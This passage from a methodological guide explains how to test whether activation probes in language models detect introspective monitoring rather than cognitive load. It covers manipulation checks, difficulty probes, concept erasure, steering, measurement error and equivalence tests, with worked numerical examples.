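A manipulation check measures whether two conditions differ, or match, in the way the design intended. Here the two families of prompts should match in load and differ in whether they request monitoring. Five measurements are useful, though each has a weakness:

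| Check | What to compare | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the shared task | How often the model names the right person | A strong model may always be right |
| Accuracy on each added operation | Formality with people's ratings, tense with the grammar, certainty with whether the name was right | Nobody can verify a reported change of strategy |
| Length | Tokens in the prompt and the reply | Equal length doesn't imply equal load |
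| Output entropy | How widely the model spreads its probability over the names | Monitoring may change it |
| Difficulty probe | The probe's score at the same token | It may respond to topic or wording |

The shared task is probably the best guide to load because its answers mean the same thing in both families. Suppose the model names the right person 90% of the time with the base prompt, 80% with three textual operations and 70% with three introspective ones. The introspective operations interfere more with the task, so they probably impose more load, and the researcher should make the textual operations harder. This comparison works only if the stories are difficult enough for the model to make errors.

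A single certainty rating can't be scored as right or wrong, but right names should tend to get higher ratings than wrong ones. To test this, the researcher can pair every right name with every wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the right name has the higher rating, counting ties as half. This share is the AUROC, and it would be 50% by chance. If it is near 50%, there is no sign that the request for monitoring had its intended effect.

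The entropy over the three names is at most log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% give 0.92 bits. If entropy differs between the families of prompts, one family may be harder for the model, or monitoring may be changing how the model decides.

### Difficulty probes and unrelated tasks

If a difficulty probe is trained on, say, mathematics problems, its training data doesn't include the wording of the key prompts, so it can't separate the families just by their instructions. But it may not measure anything relevant to them.

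Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, trained such a probe on the last prompt token in three models. On problems like those used in training, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.87 with human difficulty ratings. On another set of mathematics problems, the correlation fell to between 0.25 and 0.47. Even on the original set, adjusting for entropy, prompt length and topic reduced it to between 0.10 and 0.43. The adjustment may remove some real information about difficulty, since entropy can rise because a problem is hard. Still, the correlation in Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 0.85 to 0.10, so that model's raw scores add little information about difficulty beyond what these three simpler variables provide.

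Words alone can also predict difficulty well. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) compared probes with a model that used only weighted word counts. On competition mathematics, the probes had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the word counts and 0.15 for prompt length. The probes were worse at predicting how often the model would succeed (0.40 to 0.64), and in GPT-OSS-20B this correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the model reasoned for longer. Researchers therefore have to choose between difficulty for humans and difficulty for the model, neither of which is the same as load.

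It is best to try the probe on the textual prompts first. If its score doesn't rise when the number of operations goes from two to four, equal scores in the two families are no evidence of equal load.

### Where to read the activations

If the researcher records activations at the word "certainty" in one prompt and "formality" in the other, the difference will partly reflect the words. It is better to record at a position where every prompt has the same token. Lugoloobi and colleagues used the final tokens of the chat template, the fixed markers between the user's message and the model's reply. In the key example, these markers follow the same story sentence in both families and come just before the model writes a name. Attention can still carry information about the instructions to this position.

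The model's previous replies are also part of the context, and they may differ between the two conversations ("Omar, 4, no, no" and "Omar, 3, yes, no"). As an additional check, the researcher can write identical earlier replies into both conversations so that only the instructions differ, although those replies are then no longer the model's own.

The best token position for a probe may depend on the task. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained difficulty probes on 60 models in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*. For coding problems, half of the best probes used the last token, and the rest used one of the few tokens before it. For mathematics, the best positions were spread over the last 16 tokens. Jin and colleagues found that the link between difficulty and sparsity was less stable when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which is another reason to keep the replies short.

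Searching 80 layers and five positions means 400 tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about 20 would be significant by chance if nothing differed. The researcher should therefore choose the layer and position using one set of stories and test the result on another. All prompts that share a story belong in the same set. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) similarly keeps all activations from the same question in one set, because activations from a single chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

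The test set should also use new wordings, possibly translations, which would share even fewer words with the originals. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) tested difficulty probes in 21 languages. Probes on deep layers did well in the language they were trained on but transferred poorly to others, while probes on shallow layers transferred better. A probe could therefore fail to transfer because of the layer it was trained on, not just because of the property the researcher is looking for.

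### Operation count and introspection

To test whether metacognition contributes the same amount at every load, as the additive model assumes, the researcher adds an interaction:

y = a + b(n − 2) + cM + dM(n − 2) + error

Here n is the number of operations, and M is 1 for introspective prompts and 0 for controls. Naming the person counts as an operation, so the base prompt has one and the longest prompts have four. No introspective prompt has only one operation. Subtracting 2 from n makes c the effect of introspection at two operations, and d is the change in that effect with each further operation.

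Suppose that the control means are 10, 12, 14 and 16. Three possible outcomes for the introspective prompts are:

| Operations | Control | Load only | Constant extra effect | Effect that grows with load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | | | |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | 15 | 13 |
| 3 | 14 | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| 4 | 16 | 16 | 19 | 21 |
| Value of c | | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Value of d | | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In all three cases, a = 12 and b = 2. If load is the only influence, comparing the longest introspective prompt with the base prompt gives a difference of 6, and all of that difference is bias. Comparing prompts with equal numbers of operations gives a difference of zero.

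The constant effect and the growing one both average 3, and both are 3 at three operations, so a study that used only three-operation prompts couldn't distinguish them. If the model omits the "− 2", c becomes the effect at zero operations, and no prompt has zero operations. For the growing effect, c is then −3, which could be misread as introspection lowering the measure.

An interaction takes more data to detect than an average difference. If individual measurements are independent and have a standard deviation of 10, detecting the average difference of 3 with 80% power takes about 58 prompts for each combination of family and operation count. Detecting the interaction d = 2 takes about 196. Comparing the families on the same stories can reduce these numbers, because differences between stories cancel.

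Unequal load could also produce the last two patterns. With b = 2, the means of 15, 17 and 19 would result if each introspective prompt carried 1.5 units more load than its control. The means of 13, 17 and 21 would result if the loads were 2.5, 4.5 and 6.5, with each further introspective operation adding two units of load instead of one. A good fit to the interaction model therefore doesn't show that the additional effect is monitoring.

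### Saturation

Some measures have an upper limit. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, for example, and other measures may level off before reaching their theoretical maximum. Suppose that the true introspective means are 15, 17 and 19, but the measure stops at 17:

| Operations | Control | Introspective, true | Introspective, measured | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 15 | 3 |
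| 3 | 14 | 17 | 17 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 19 | 17 | 1 |

The effect of introspection seems to shrink under heavy load, as it would if the model had less capacity left for monitoring. The measure's limit doesn't show in the control means because they stay below it. To check for saturation, the researcher can add controls with five and six operations. Without a limit, their means should be about 18 and 20. If they stay at 17, the apparent interaction comes from the measure.

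A change of scale can also do the opposite and make a constant effect seem to grow. If the researcher squares the same true means, the differences become 81, 93 and 105. This matters for activation norms because some analyses use the norm and others use its square. An interaction is more convincing if it appears on every reasonable scale, or if the difference changes sign, because a scale that keeps the values in order cannot turn a positive difference into a negative one.

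### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can separate the families because it has memorised their wordings. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a test for this kind of problem. They trained probes on an early language model, ELMo, to identify parts of speech. In the control task, they gave each word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe could only learn these tags by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

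| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with a hidden layer memorises much better, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the activations. Comparing layers by accuracy alone can also mislead. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 versus 31.4).

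Later work disputes the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random tag makes the task unnatural, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags. Its selectivity score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the activations, which also accounts for how hard the labels are to learn. But selectivity is still in use, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a baseline for probes.

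For the key prompts, the researcher could give each wording of the instructions a random label and keep that label across all stories. If a probe learns these labels about as well as the real ones, it may only be recognising the wordings. High selectivity, meaning much better accuracy on the real labels than on the random ones, doesn't rule out load. If all introspective prompts carry more load, a probe can use load to predict the real labels without memorising the wordings.

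### Removing a load direction

If load moves activations in one direction and monitoring moves them in another, the researcher can remove the load direction and see whether the families still differ. The load direction should come only from non-introspective prompts, for instance the average for four textual operations minus the average for two. Neutral filler can make the prompts equally long. If u is this direction scaled to length 1, the corrected activation is

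h′ = h − (h · u)u

In two dimensions, suppose the load direction u is (1, 0) and the average difference between introspective and control prompts is (3, 2). Removing the component along u leaves (0, 2), which load along u can't explain. If the difference were (3, 0) instead, removing that component would leave (0, 0).

The weights of a linear probe are a poor choice for u because, as Mehrafarin and Konstas explain, they also cancel noise and needn't point along the difference between two classes. Suppose the first coordinate is load plus noise and the second is only the same noise. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers load perfectly, but removing that direction leaves both coordinates equal to the noise plus half the load. Removing the difference between means, (1, 0), eliminates the load.

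More general methods for this are known as concept erasure. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) describes several. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the direction it uses, and repeats until no linear classifier succeeds. LEACE makes the covariance between the activations and the concept zero while changing the activations as little as possible. Both can also remove related information. For example, if a profession is associated with one gender, erasing gender from CVs also erases some information about the profession.

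SPLICE removes a concept while preserving the activations' covariance with a chosen label. It would be unsuitable here if the label were "introspective" or "control". For two groups, this covariance is proportional to the difference between their means, so SPLICE would preserve the difference that the researcher wants to test. If load alone caused that difference, SPLICE could not both preserve it and remove load.

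*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes that nonlinear predictors can still recover a concept after linear erasure. Avitan and Goldberg (2026) address this in *MANCE* by changing activations repeatedly while keeping them close to natural patterns, which is also meant to protect correlated concepts. They report the best results so far on nonlinear erasure.

A difference that disappears when the load direction is removed is hard to interpret, because load may have caused it or monitoring may share that direction. A difference that remains is more informative, though it could still come from wording or from a part of load that the direction missed. It would help to check that removing random directions has little effect, and that the model's chosen name can still be decoded after the load direction is removed. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) made a similar check by testing text embeddings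 on unrelated tasks after removing unwanted information from them.

### Decoding across loads

Another test is to train a probe to separate introspective from control prompts with two operations, then apply it to prompts with four. If it still separates them, it isn't relying on something specific to two-operation prompts.

Accuracy can make a probe appear to fail when it still separates the two families. A probe that used the measure in the earlier table, where the effect is constant, would put its threshold at 13.5, halfway between 12 and 15. At four operations, the means are 16 and 19, so the probe would classify most prompts as introspective and score about 50%, even though the families are still just as far apart. AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on how the probe ranks the prompts.

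A stricter version gives the controls the higher load by comparing introspective prompts that require two operations with controls that require four. A probe that detects only load should score the controls higher, giving an AUROC below 50%. If the AUROC stays well above 50% on new wordings, load that grows with the number of operations is unlikely to explain the result. A lower AUROC is harder to interpret, since the probe may respond to both monitoring and load.

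Some loss of probe performance across loads is normal. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied hidden states into a run without written reasoning and trained probes to identify the states that led the model to the correct answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' average AUROC was 84% on held-out questions from the same task, 71% on other tasks of the same type and 65% on tasks of different types. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that language models trained at one difficulty level generalise less well as the gap to the test level widens. That result is about training whole models, so it is only an analogy for probes.

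Researchers can hold out other factors besides load when testing probes. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) tests probes across benchmarks, subject areas and token positions. With the key prompts, researchers could similarly train a probe on certainty and strategy and test it on surprise and doubt.

### Steering monitoring and task performance separately

To test whether the model uses the information that a probe finds, the researcher can remove load from the introspective direction and then steer along it. The researcher then measures how often the model names the right person and how well its certainty separates right names from wrong ones. If the direction contributes to monitoring, steering should change how well certainty separates the names but not how often the model is right. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes the expected failures as first-order,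 where the answer is wrong, and second-order, where the answer is right but the confidence is miscalibrated.

One such result is a single dissociation. It could arise simply because certainty ratings are easier to disturb than names. In a double dissociation, a second intervention has the opposite effect:

| Steered direction | Naming accuracy | How well certainty separates right from wrong names |
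|---|---|---|
| Introspection, with load removed | Unchanged | Changes |
| Load | Changes | Unchanged |

A single load signal wouldn't easily produce a double dissociation, though even a double dissociation doesn't prove that the mechanisms are separate. The result in the lower row may be hard to obtain, because a large change in naming accuracy can also affect how informative the ratings look. An efficiency measure such as the M-ratio reduces this problem.

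No published study appears to have found both halves for monitoring. The closest result is in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, where a learned steering vector improved the detection of injected concepts. *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes that the vector left the underlying computation largely intact, and takes this to suggest that reports depend heavily on the model's criterion for saying yes. The researcher should therefore measure whether certainty distinguishes right names from wrong ones, not whether the model reports more certainty, because steering that raises every rating by one point doesn't improve monitoring.

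A load-like direction can affect task performance. When Lugoloobi and Russell steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B towards "easy", it solved more problems. Steering towards "hard" mostly lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems. The "easy" direction also made responses shorter and added more code, so accuracy may have changed because the model worked differently.

Steering experiments also need controls, as a different intervention by Lee and colleagues shows. They scaled the outputs of attention heads that they had linked to easy or hard problems, to try to lower the difficulty score on a separately trained probe. In Llama, the score fell by 0.27, compared with 0.06 for heads matched on activation size and almost no change for random heads. In Qwen, it fell by 0.14, which would have looked like a small success if they had not also tested random heads, which lowered it by 0.37.

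Adding a vector also changes the length of the activation, which can disrupt the output. Mehrafarin and Konstas avoided this by rotating the last hidden state while keeping its length. With a separate direction for each question, Llama's accuracy without written reasoning rose from 46% to 85%. A large increase was expected because they had built each direction from states already known to produce the right answer. With directions averaged over each task, accuracy stayed at 46%. An averaged introspective direction might fail in the same way even if the model monitors itself on every question.

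### Measurement error in load

When prompts don't match well, a researcher may measure the load of each prompt and adjust for it in the regression. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows why this often fails. In its example, ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths both rise on hot days and correlate at 0.49. Adjusting for the recorded temperature removes the correlation. Adjusting instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.4, leaves a correlation of 0.33. This false correlation was statistically significant in 92% of the simulations.

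A count of operations or a probe score is a similarly imperfect measure of load. If r is the share of its variance within each family that reflects true load, the bias left after adjustment is

(1 − r) × b(L_M − L_C)

With b = 2 and loads of 4 and 1, the original bias is 6. Adjusting for load with a score whose reliability is 0.4 reduces the bias to 3.6, and a reliability of 0.8 reduces it to 1.2. If the loads are equal, the bias is zero at any reliability, so matching the loads is safer than adjusting for them.

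More data doesn't solve the problem. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that at a reliability of 0.4, the false-positive rate is 48% with 3,000 observations and moderate correlations, and 76% with 30,000 observations, even when the correlations are weaker.

They also found that a moderately reliable measure could give more false positives than a very poor one. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* (Zoh, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this result depends on assuming equal reliability for the variable of interest and the confounder. If the variable of interest has no measurement error, the false relation shrinks steadily as the confounder's reliability improves. Here the researcher knows exactly which prompts request monitoring, so a more reliable measure of load always reduces the false relation.

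Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate an unobserved variable from several imperfect measures and allow for their errors. Load could be estimated from accuracy on the shared task and scores on two different probes. This would work poorly if topic affected all three measures in the same way, because the estimate could then reflect topic instead of load.

### When monitoring creates load

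The main objection to matching on total load is that monitoring itself adds load. If the model has to keep updating an estimate of its certainty, that load is part of the effect of monitoring. A control with the same total load then removes part of the effect, which is called over-adjustment.

Suppose that monitoring raises the measure by 3 directly and also adds one unit of load, which raises it by another 2. Comparing monitoring with a control that lacks the added load gives a difference of 5. If the control includes an extra unit of textual work to match that load, the difference is 3. Both differences are correct. The first is the total effect of monitoring, including the load it creates, and the second is the direct effect, which load can't explain.

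Researchers can't tell from the data alone whether load is a confounder or a consequence of monitoring. Zoh and colleagues point out that the same statistical test applies in both cases. The researcher has to decide from the design, for example by asking whether the extra work comes from monitoring or only from the format of the reply.

The direct effect is the relevant one for an activation signature. If monitoring changes the measure only by creating load, other kinds of load will change it too, so the measure can't be used to detect monitoring. Monitoring still has an effect in that case, but it acts through load. Reporting both comparisons, one matched on the number of operations and the other on the manipulation checks, avoids treating either as the whole answer.

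Monitoring could make the model more accurate, lengthen its replies or change its output entropy. If the researcher adjusts for these variables or keeps only correct replies, part of the effect of monitoring may disappear. Prompt length is safer to adjust for because it is fixed before the model runs.

### Equivalence tests

A non-significant difference doesn't establish that two conditions are the same, since a small or noisy study can miss a large effect. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the conditions differ by enough to matter. The researcher decides in advance on the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin, and tests whether the true difference is smaller than this in either direction. At the usual 5% level for each side, the conditions count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

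Suppose one operation changes the measure by 2 and the researcher chooses a margin of 1, or half an operation. With a standard deviation of 10 and 200 independent prompts in each family, an observed difference of zero has a 90% interval of about −1.6 to 1.6, which is too wide to claim equivalence. With 2,000 prompts in each, the interval is about −0.5 to 0.5, which is narrow enough. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of showing equivalence requires about 1,700 prompts in each family.

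Manipulation checks and steering need the same test, because both depend on something staying unchanged. If naming accuracy is 70% with and without steering, the 90% interval for the difference is roughly ±27 percentage points with 16 independent questions in each condition, and about ±5 points with 500.

### From results to conclusions

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The manipulation checks show unequal load | None about monitoring until the prompts match better |
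| No significant difference, but a wide interval | None, because the study may have missed an effect |
| The families are equivalent at every operation count | Requesting monitoring changes this measure by less than the margin; the model may monitor itself under both prompts |
| Constant extra effect, with matching checks | The families differ in more than operation count; wording and undetected load are still possible |
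| Effect that grows with load, without saturation | Introspective operations add more to the measure than textual ones; they may also cost more |
| The difference disappears without the load direction | Load caused it, or monitoring shares that direction |
| The difference survives removal and a probe passes the reversed-load test on new wordings | Load is an unlikely explanation; the request for monitoring, or self-reference, has a specific effect |
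| Steering changes how well certainty separates right from wrong names, with equivalent task accuracy | The direction affects the model's confidence judgements and not just its style |
| Steering along load and introspection gives a double dissociation | A single load signal is unlikely to explain both results |
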